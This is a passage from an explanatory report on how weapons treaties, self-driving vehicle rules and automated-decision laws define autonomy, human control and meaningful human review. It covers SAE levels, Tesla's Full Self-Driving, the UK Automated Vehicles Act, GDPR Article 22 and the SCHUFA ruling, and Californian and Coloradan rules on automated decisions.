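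The exception could still allow a supervisor who is one in name only, because a government could claim that whoever clicks has "determined" the specific target. The best answer is the chair's phrase "have themselves determined", since a person who accepts a machine's proposal unread has hardly determined anything. But he used the phrase to explain what a specific group is, not what counts as approving a single target.

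The drawback of the capability test is that it covers weapons that people normally keep under close control. The table applies the four definitions to some older weapons.

| Weapon and use | UK, 2017 | China, 2018 | Red Cross | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at one radar that the crew has located | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Harpy searching an area for any radar | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
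| Phalanx firing automatically | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Phalanx with an officer approving each engagement | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside, unless approving counts as determining the target |

The draft probably covers too much in the last row. A ship's gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, with an officer consenting each time, is very different from the weapons that worry most governments in Geneva. Sari notes that some of these governments warned in March 2026 that the draft could extend to existing weapons that armies can use lawfully.

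How much this overreach matters depends on the rules for weapons that fit the description. The December draft prohibited only the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. It set conditions for using the rest, many of which a well-run navy already meets for its air defences. The overreach would become a serious problem if governments later used the same description for a broad ban. They could then exempt certain systems, as the Pentagon does when it excuses some supervised defensive weapons from senior review. The December draft allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

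### Control as a separate duty

Paragraph 25 can afford to ignore delegated authority because other paragraphs deal with it. The December draft stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States were to ensure it by measures that included:

- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself;
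- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- making sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keeping it within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects;
- having a person assess the legal obligations.

Most of these are terms of a delegation, like the 5,000-euro limit on the purchasing model. A commander who sends a drone over a stretch of desert for an hour, with at most three attacks on armoured vehicles, delegates much less authority than one who sends it over a province for a week. The same drone could fly both missions, and paragraph 25 would classify it the same way in each. The capability test determines which weapons the rules cover, and the duty of control then limits what commanders may leave to those weapons.

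This arrangement also handles operators who supervise in name only better than the definition could. Once a weapon is in the class, the rules apply whether or not it has an operator, so the debate can turn to whether the operator exercises any judgment. The December draft called for training, understandable controls and measures against automation bias. It did not specify how much time or information an operator needs, and the term "context-appropriate" largely leaves that to each state.

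The final report keeps a requirement of control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise that control, according to the chair's presentation at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But other parts became weaker in the last days of the talks. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

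The chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because governments could not agree whether it should use "shall" or "should", as another United Nations transcript shows. Under the December draft, states were not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. After these cuts, the text identifies weapons by their capabilities, which designers largely determine, but many of its remaining safeguards concern how commanders use them.

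Governments also disagree about what the remaining wording requires. In its statement on the last day, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not demand constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the text doesn't rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand. This is a fair reading of the measures in the December draft, which were mostly limits set in advance. Russia went further at the preparatory meeting, where it called human control important but wanted to leave its forms and methods to each state. That would make the duty hard for anyone else to enforce.

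### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate ended with their report. They recommended that the convention's Review Conference, held every five years or so, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of starting treaty negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. Austria said the report fell well below its expectations and argued that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve anything.

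There were two proposals for negotiations beforehand. Seven states asked for 25 days of talks and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the convention) in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

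The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers prevented one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. The seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) supported the mandate, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

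The members approved a final document that gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. JURIST does not report whether the conference formally endorsed the experts' elements, including paragraph 25. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

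Leaving the legal form open could unsettle the definition. A government with thousands of air-defence guns can accept a broad description in a voluntary framework, since it can decide how to apply the description. If the text seems likely to become a treaty, that government has a reason to ask again for the words "designed to", or for a list of exempt weapons. Subparagraph C of paragraph 25 allows this, because it makes the description without prejudice to future understandings.

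## Self-driving vehicles: SAE levels and the UK Automated Vehicles Act

The main standard for self-driving cars, J3016, relies on what the maker designed a system to do, a basis that governments in Geneva rejected for describing autonomous weapons. SAE International, an engineering association, first issued J3016 in 2014 and now develops it with ISO. The current edition dates from April 2021, and ISO has listed the version it shares with SAE for revision. J3016 defines six levels by how a person and a system divide the work of driving, and regulators have written those levels into law.

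### How the levels divide the work

SAE defines the levels with three terms:

- The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing where or when to travel.
- The fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of its operating conditions. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop.
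- The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the maker designed a feature, such as motorways in fair weather or the streets of one city.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | No set limits |
| 1 | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person | Limited |
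| 2 | System | Person, who supervises the system | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, usually when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

An SAE level describes what the manufacturer expects the person and the system to do, whether or not they do it. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car still has the job of taking over when the system signals them to.

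SAE treats its levels as names for different arrangements between driver and system, not as a ranking of how well a car drives. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades because they run without a driver on enclosed tracks, where nothing gets in their way. A Level 3 car that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs much better technology. SAE also recommends always giving the operating conditions along with the level, since "Level 4" alone could mean a parking feature or a city taxi.

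### Why SAE avoids the word "autonomous"

SAE advises against calling cars autonomous. According to SAE, robotics researchers long used the word for systems with "the ability and authority" to make decisions independently, so it covered both capability and delegated authority. People later used it for almost any automated system. Some now reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American states have used it for roughly Level 3 and above.

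SAE has two further objections to the word "autonomous". A car that depends on outside data is cooperating with other systems, so it is not fully independent. Even the most advanced driving system follows its users' commands, so it does not govern itself. SAE also avoids the everyday use of "control", because lawyers and engineers mean different things by it.

### The manufacturer's intention sets the level

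According to SAE, no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. A test drive may show that a car can cross a junction, but not whether its maker expects someone to be watching. The manufacturer therefore assigns the level based on its design intent, so buyers and regulators can know the level before the car goes on sale.

The weakness of the SAE levels is that two cars can drive identically and have different levels, because one company tells the driver to supervise and the other doesn't. J3016 leaves it to the manufacturer to decide whether a feature is Level 2, although it describes Level 2 features as capable of only limited detection of events and response to them, which sounds like a limit on capability.

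### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers, changes lanes, stops at traffic lights and turns at junctions while the person behind the wheel watches. It can perform the whole driving task for long stretches, but Tesla treats it as Level 2. Tesla's product page, quoted in *A bike-first standard for “self-driving” claims* by the Californian cycling group CalBike, states that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous".

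The label matters because California's rules for putting autonomous vehicles into public use, as they stood in the California Code of Regulations before this year's changes, covered only Levels 3, 4 and 5. A company that declared its feature Level 2 did not need a permit under them.

Critics challenged this in 2021, when Tesla was letting some customers test a beta version. They relied on a rule in J3016 that a feature designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. The engineer Philip Koopman (2021) argued that the classification depended on whether Tesla intended the feature to eventually work without a driver. If so, the beta was an unfinished Level 4 system and the customers were its test drivers. Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, concluded that American states should class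 the release as Level 3 or 4. They wanted Tesla to work with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to qualify the customers as testers under state law.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021) drew a similar conclusion from California's rules, which provide for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver. If having a driver took a car outside the rules, that provision would apply to nothing. The testing rules' definition of "autonomous mode" supports this argument. Before this year's changes, *Section 227.02* of the California Code of Regulations applied the term to a vehicle when technology performed the driving task, "with or without" a person actively supervising it.

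The counterargument is that Tesla's drivers do have to supervise Full Self-Driving. California's DMV initially left the feature outside its rules because it needs a human driver, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving regulation process to be further examined by California DMV*, though the department later reopened the question. If the software can't yet drive safely alone, the driver's supervision is necessary. Calling the feature Level 4 might also be more dangerous than the present label, because it could encourage customers to stop watching the road.

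Both sides can cite J3016, because a company's design intent could mean either the feature it sells today or the product it is working towards. The critics' reading is more convincing for a beta, which is by definition unfinished. Level 2 would be correct if Tesla planned to keep the feature permanently supervised. Either way, the level depends on the company's plans. A professional test driver and an ordinary customer could sit at the same junction in cars running identical software. The professional's employer would need a permit because it has declared that it is building a robotaxi, while the untrained customer would need only a driving licence. This is a gap if the rules are meant to protect the public from unfinished driving software.

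Better software could make the gap more serious. A driver whose Level 2 feature makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles will stay alert. If the feature improves to one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, it is still Level 2, but someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will face about one a year and may well be looking at a phone when it happens.

The California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that Tesla had used the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly in its marketing. The finding is consistent with treating the feature as Level 2, since a car that needs constant supervision is not fully self-driving. Tesla has since gone to court to overturn the decision.

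### California's new rules

California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, which it is phasing in. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes how a manufacturer gets permission to operate commercially:

1. It tests its vehicles with a safety driver.
2. It tests them without a driver.
3. It applies for commercial deployment, with a structured safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

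Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The DMV can later limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it operates. Police can report a vehicle's traffic violations to its manufacturer. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must still meet the separate requirements of the state's utilities commission.

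Under these rules, a company gains delegated authority in steps as it gathers evidence of capability, and the DMV can take some of that authority back. The minimum mileage is weak evidence of safety by itself. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research on Waymo's robotaxis that covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, more than a thousand times the minimum. Most of the evidence of safety will therefore have to come from the safety case.

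The DMV has also considered relying less on manufacturers' own labels. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which explains a draft of the rules, lists evidence the department may use to decide whether a vehicle is autonomous, including manufacturers' demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage. This would help when a company shows its car driving itself in a video and then declares it Level 2. But California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7*, another draft document, still defined an automated driving feature by SAE's Levels 3 to 5. Officials using that definition would have to infer a car's level from its behaviour, although SAE says the level depends on the maker's intention.

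### Robotaxis and federal action

A robotaxi with nobody supervising it can't be Level 2. Waymo has run such services for years, and Tesla has now joined it. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the company's cars in Austin, Texas, appeared to be operating fully autonomously. On 3 September Tesla announced that its fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* puts Waymo's lead at 200 million miles. "Unsupervised" here means without a safety monitor in the car, so someone could still be watching remotely.

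A car without a steering wheel leaves its maker less room to choose an SAE level. In July, Curry (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* that Tesla had been testing such a car, the Cybercab, on Austin's roads. By October, Tesla said that customers might receive Cybercabs before the end of the year, but Dow (2026) wrote in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that customers would not be able to use them. Nobody on board can drive a Cybercab, so its owner cannot use it until it is allowed to drive unsupervised.

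Curry reports that new federal rules could make it easier to deploy vehicles without manual controls. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would set federal safety standards for autonomous vehicles and strengthen the federal road safety agency's powers, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Relaxing the rules on manual controls would help the Cybercab but would not settle how to classify a car that has a steering wheel and a supervising driver.

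### The UK Act: how a car is travelling, and how well

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not use SAE's levels. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, not an individual, is controlling its motion, and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". The Act uses the word "control", which SAE avoids, but limits it to the vehicle's motion.

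This definition describes what is happening on a particular journey. A car travels autonomously if its driver has switched on a Level 2 feature and fallen asleep, even if the car is drifting off the road. However well it drives, a prototype robotaxi does not travel autonomously while a safety driver is watching the road or someone in a control room is monitoring it, ready to brake.

The Act deals with ability separately, in its "self-driving test". To pass, a vehicle must be designed or adapted with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so "safely and legally". It travels legally if the risk of it committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Officials assess the vehicle for particular places and circumstances, so it could pass for motorways but fail for city centres.

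A car that passes the test still needs the transport secretary's authorisation before it may drive itself. The authorisation must specify which features it covers, where they may operate, and whether they need a "user-in-charge", a person in the car in a position to take control. A company must take responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes.

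| Situation | SAE level | Travelling autonomously under the UK Act? | Legal position once the UK Act is fully in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 feature on, driver watching | 2 | No | Driver is responsible |
| Level 2 feature on, driver asleep | 2 | Yes | No authorisation, so driver is responsible |
| Prototype robotaxi, safety driver watching | 4 | No | Driver is responsible; company can seek a permit to carry passengers |
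| Robotaxi with nobody watching | 4 | Yes | Needs an authorisation and a licensed operator |

Of the definitions in AI laws, defence directives and technical standards, the UK Act's comes closest to testing capability and delegated authority separately. The self-driving test covers what the car can do, the authorisation records what the state lets it do, and "autonomously" describes whether a person is actually driving or watching. Even a very capable car must have someone in control, or in a position to take control, if it has no authorisation. Once the relevant section is in force, it will be an offence to use a car on the road without such a person, unless the car has an authorised feature and a licensed operator oversees the journey. If the car kills someone, the maximum sentence will be life imprisonment.

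The separation is incomplete, because the self-driving test still includes the maker's intention. A company could sell a car that performs the whole driving task, say it designed the car for supervised use, and never apply for authorisation, much as Tesla has done in California. The driver would then have full legal responsibility, and public safety would depend on the driver's attention. The Act handles prototypes better. Its permits for passenger services cover vehicles in trials "with the aim of developing" self-driving ones, so a trial with a safety driver can still come under the permit scheme.

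The Act also deters companies from advertising a car as self-driving when its manual says a driver must supervise it. Ministers can reserve certain words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and using them to market other vehicles is an offence. It is also an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether it can safely drive itself. Courts must assume that it can't, so a company cannot defend itself by proving that its car drives very well. Either offence can carry up to two years in prison.

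### What is not yet in force

The official text of the Automated Vehicles Act, updated to June 2026, lists the self-driving test, the authorisation scheme and the offence of confusing marketing as not yet in force. The rules on permits for passenger services have applied since 15 May 2026, and the power to reserve words for authorised vehicles has been in force for limited purposes since January.

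The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The minister responsible published a draft for comment on 17 June (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

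The Act requires the principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government proposes to set the standard at that minimum, which it considers safer than average driving because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious for machines that never get tired. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or how to measure it. The draft identifies behaviours that officials can test, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. SAE's objection that tests can't establish a level doesn't apply here, because officials only need to know whether the car drives well enough in the places where it will operate.

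### Handing control back

In some authorised cars, the user-in-charge will be free to stop watching the road until the car issues a transition demand, the Act's term for a request to take over. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way it is driven, but is still responsible for matters such as being qualified to drive and paying tolls. That protection normally ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out.

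Suppose a car on a motorway gives its user ten seconds' notice, a figure invented for this example. The user's criminal liability for a crash depends on when it happens:

- After five seconds, with the car still driving, the user is not liable for how it drives.
- After eight seconds, if the user took the wheel at six, the user is protected only if the offence results from something the car did earlier and the user's own driving since then met the standard of a careful and competent driver.
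- After twelve seconds, with no response from the user, the protection has gone, unless the crash happened because the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response, as its authorisation required.

The rule sets a clear deadline, but a person who has been reading for an hour may not be ready to drive by then. SAE compares the user's readiness to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching it. Driving takes more than noticing an alarm, because someone who grabs the wheel after four seconds may not yet have seen the lorry in the next lane.

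The Act requires the government to aim for a notice period long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but doesn't specify how many seconds that is. The draft safety principles don't cover the handover, which the government leaves to other parts of the rules. A car that could always reach a safe stop by itself would depend much less on the user, and the Act aims for this as far as is reasonably practicable. But according to SAE, some Level 3 cars may respond to an inattentive user by stopping in their lane, and the Act doesn't settle whether stopping in a motorway lane would count as dealing safely with the situation.

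## Laws on automated decisions about people

Laws on automated decisions about people are the clearest examples of a delegation test. They apply when software decides who gets a loan, a job or a public benefit and no person takes a real part in the decision, whether the software is a table of points or an advanced AI model. They mostly don't depend on the software's ability, whereas the UK's rules for self-driving cars depend partly on how well a car drives. Most are data protection laws, and their central terms are "automated" and "human involvement" rather than "autonomy".

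### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A recital gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

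The EU's Court of Justice explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

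Article 22 doesn't specify how much a person has to do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. Under a literal reading, a bank could avoid the ban by having a clerk click "refuse" whenever the software recommends it.

### Why a credit score counts as a decision

The 2023 SCHUFA judgment made that escape harder. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that uses statistics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, and sells the score to lenders. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each will behave as the group has.

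A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

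Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met, and the court found that the score met them all:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
- It must affect the person significantly. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received too low a score refused the loan "in almost all cases".

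The score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted, OQ could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its scores, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know it.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that Article 22 would still apply even if bank staff were involved, because they almost always followed the score. This fairly describes the ruling's effect, but the court did not examine how bank staff worked. It looked instead at an earlier step, the scoring, in which no one took part.

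The ruling makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how strongly its customers rely on its scores. If a landlord treats a score as one of ten things to consider, it may not be a decision, even though the same software would produce the same score for a customer who relied on it strongly. A delegation test can be expected to work this way, but it is awkward for the agency, which can't see from its own records how strongly each customer relies on the score. The court also gave no figure for "strongly", so it is unclear whether the ruling still covers a bank that departs from the score in one case out of five.

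The judgment left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. According to Michalsons, a South African law firm, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which was to decide whether German law authorises the scoring.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, in a package separate from the one that amended the AI Act. The change would let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that member states dropped the change from a draft compromise. In June 2026 the European Parliament had not settled its position and negotiations between the institutions had not started, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. The original wording stays in force unless the institutions agree on a change.

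### The UK: "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The new rules have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, as in credit scoring.

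The definition is stricter than the old wording, because a decision no longer counts as human just because someone approved it without thinking. But the law now restricts automated decisions less, and the old general ban applies mainly to those that use sensitive data such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organisation may rely entirely on software if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

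Human review therefore has two roles in UK law, as LOTI points out in *Humans in the lead* (2026), its guide for London's local authorities. Review helps determine whether a decision was solely automated, and an organisation may also have to provide it afterwards. LOTI advises that review must be "more than a token gesture".

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. They could rule out approvals given without reading the case, or declare that a ten-second check is enough.

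The same Act has a much looser test for the intelligence services. A decision there is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no person "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The decision therefore falls outside the rule if an officer could have intervened but never looked at the file, whereas that unused opportunity would not exempt a bank's decision.

### California: three conditions for a human reviewer

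California has written the most specific conditions. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the state's regulations on this technology apply to such decisions from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially" replaces, a person's decision. A business substantially replaces human decisions if it uses the output "without human involvement".

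Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out what involvement requires. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The clerk who approves everything without reading it fails the second condition, so the business must comply as if the clerk were not there. It must tell people about the technology beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

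An earlier draft from the CPPA, the state's privacy agency, also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Businesses objected that this could include almost any office software, and Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the agency narrowed the definition to technology that replaces human decision-makers. The change moved California from a test of whether technology influences a decision to a test of whether the decision is delegated to it, while Colorado has gone the other way.

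### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, assess impacts and guard against discrimination. It never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as mainly about notices and consumer rights.

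The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers technology whose output will "materially influence" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or recommending a decision. Even if a recruiter studies every application, the technology is still covered if a score changed the result.

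Someone who gets a bad outcome can ask for "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the output. They must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". A business cannot avoid the law by adding an approval button, because approval doesn't affect whether the business is covered. The drawback is that nobody is obliged to examine the decision properly until the applicant complains.

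The table applies the four laws to a recruitment tool that scores job applicants. It assumes that the Californian business is large enough for the regulations to cover it.

| How the office uses the tool | GDPR | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects applicants with nobody involved | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A clerk approves each rejection unread | Probably covered since SCHUFA | Covered | Covered | Covered |
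| A recruiter reads each application and the score, then decides | Outside, unless the score settles nearly every case | Outside | Outside | Covered if the score affects the outcome |

Colorado's law also has a gap, because it excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A language model could condense a forty-page application into five lines and omit the applicant's most relevant job. The recruiter would still formally make the decision, but would base it on the summary. A lawyer might argue that the law covers such a summary because it involves an inference that influences the outcome, but checking this would require comparing the summary with the application.

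Enforcement may also start late. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that a federal court had ordered the attorney general not to pursue violations of that law or its replacement if they occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still gave 1 January as the start date.

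### The official who approves everything

Under the newer laws, an approval doesn't count if the reviewer didn't read the case. This closes the gap in the wording of the law, but an inspector still has to find out whether the reviewer considered the case. The log shows only a name, a time and a click, which can be the same whether or not the reviewer read carefully.

Researchers doubted the value of such reviewers well before these laws. Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms without making them safer. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it, which none of the four laws requires.

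More recent experiments support the doubt. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally well qualified but differed in apparent race. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no group, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people followed them up to 90% of the time. Because the candidates were equally good, no single choice was a mistake, and participants may have seen little reason to disagree with the AI. Discrimination can get past a reviewer in a real office in the same way, because each decision looks acceptable on its own and the reviewer doesn't see the pattern across them.

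Training may not be enough to prevent this. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The study had no group that worked without advice, so part of the difference could be due to correct advice helping the others. Still, doctors who were free to ignore the advice did not fully correct for its errors. These doctors would probably meet California's conditions on knowledge and authority, and Colorado's on training.

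Most of the conditions in these laws concern the reviewer's authority, training and access to information. These are easy to document, and a business whose reviewers lack them clearly has no real review. The most important condition is that the reviewer actually analyses each case, which is also the hardest to check.

### Why better systems are harder to check

A system's growing capability can weaken a delegation test, even though capability is not part of the test, because people check less when a system is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua described a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI help of differing quality. Those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. They spent less time and effort, and were more likely simply to accept the recommendation.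 Anthropic's figures on coding agents are consistent with this. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted more.

This can make results worse. Suppose a lender's software gets 10 of every 1,000 applications wrong, and alert reviewers catch 8 of those errors, leaving 2 people with a wrong decision. The lender then buys better software that gets only 5 wrong. If the reviewers relax and catch just 1, 4 people get a wrong decision, twice as many as before. The law treats both arrangements as human decisions as long as the reviewers appear to be doing their job.

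If the software improves further and makes only one error in 1,000, the lender does better than it did with alert reviewers, even if nobody checks anything. A delegation test then arguably protects only the formality of human review. But the one person wrongly refused still needs somebody to listen, and the low error rate may not last. If the software starts to fail because the economy has changed or a supplier has altered its data, reviewers who have found no errors for two years are unlikely to notice quickly.

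More accurate software also makes it harder for an inspector to tell from the record whether an official is checking its recommendations. Suppose an official has approved 1,000 recommendations without changing any. If the software is wrong once in 100 cases, a careful official should have found about ten errors, so the record is suspicious. If it is wrong once in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that there were no errors to find. To tell a careful official from a careless one, the inspector would have to insert some deliberately wrong recommendations, much as airport security tests its staff with images of weapons.

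Businesses in Colorado are already arguing about when an output materially influences a decision. The attorney general must write rules for the new law, and can add presumptions on this question. The law firm Seyfarth explains that under the proposals, influence is presumed if, for example, the software scores someone, the decision-maker reviews the score, and the outcome is consistent with it. The business can then present evidence that a person exercised independent judgment. The first draft offered two standards for this. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the second would make it easier for businesses to stay outside the law. The attorney general's office adopted that standard in its October draft.

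*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw argues that it "penalizes accuracy" because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software triggers it. The logic is right, since an excellent reviewer with excellent software will nearly always agree with it, and SCHUFA's "almost all cases" has the same weakness. But a presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the business is the one that can record what its reviewer read and why. Crenshaw would drop agreement as a trigger and rely instead on factors such as authority, independent review and the ability to reject the result. Of these, only independent review would distinguish a real reviewer from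 the clerk, and without the presumption the state would have to show that it hadn't happened.

### A simple formula under the same rule

The other complaint about delegation tests is that they are too broad, because they treat a crude formula and an advanced model alike. California's agency, the CPPA, accepted this openly. It removed references to AI from its regulations and explained that they protect privacy "regardless of the particular technology at issue". The National Law Review notes that the regulations cover basic rule-based credit scoring, and can cover even a spreadsheet if it replaces human decisions. Colorado is somewhat more lenient and excludes calculators, as well as spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning.

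Crenshaw wants Colorado to exempt all tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-offs, because they "exercise no discretion of their own". The lenders' association AFSA similarly argues that software which refuses everyone below a certain credit score only does faster what a clerk with a rulebook used to do (AFSA, 2026). On this view, a person made the decision by choosing the cut-off, much as a commander exercises judgment over a weapon by setting its limits in advance.

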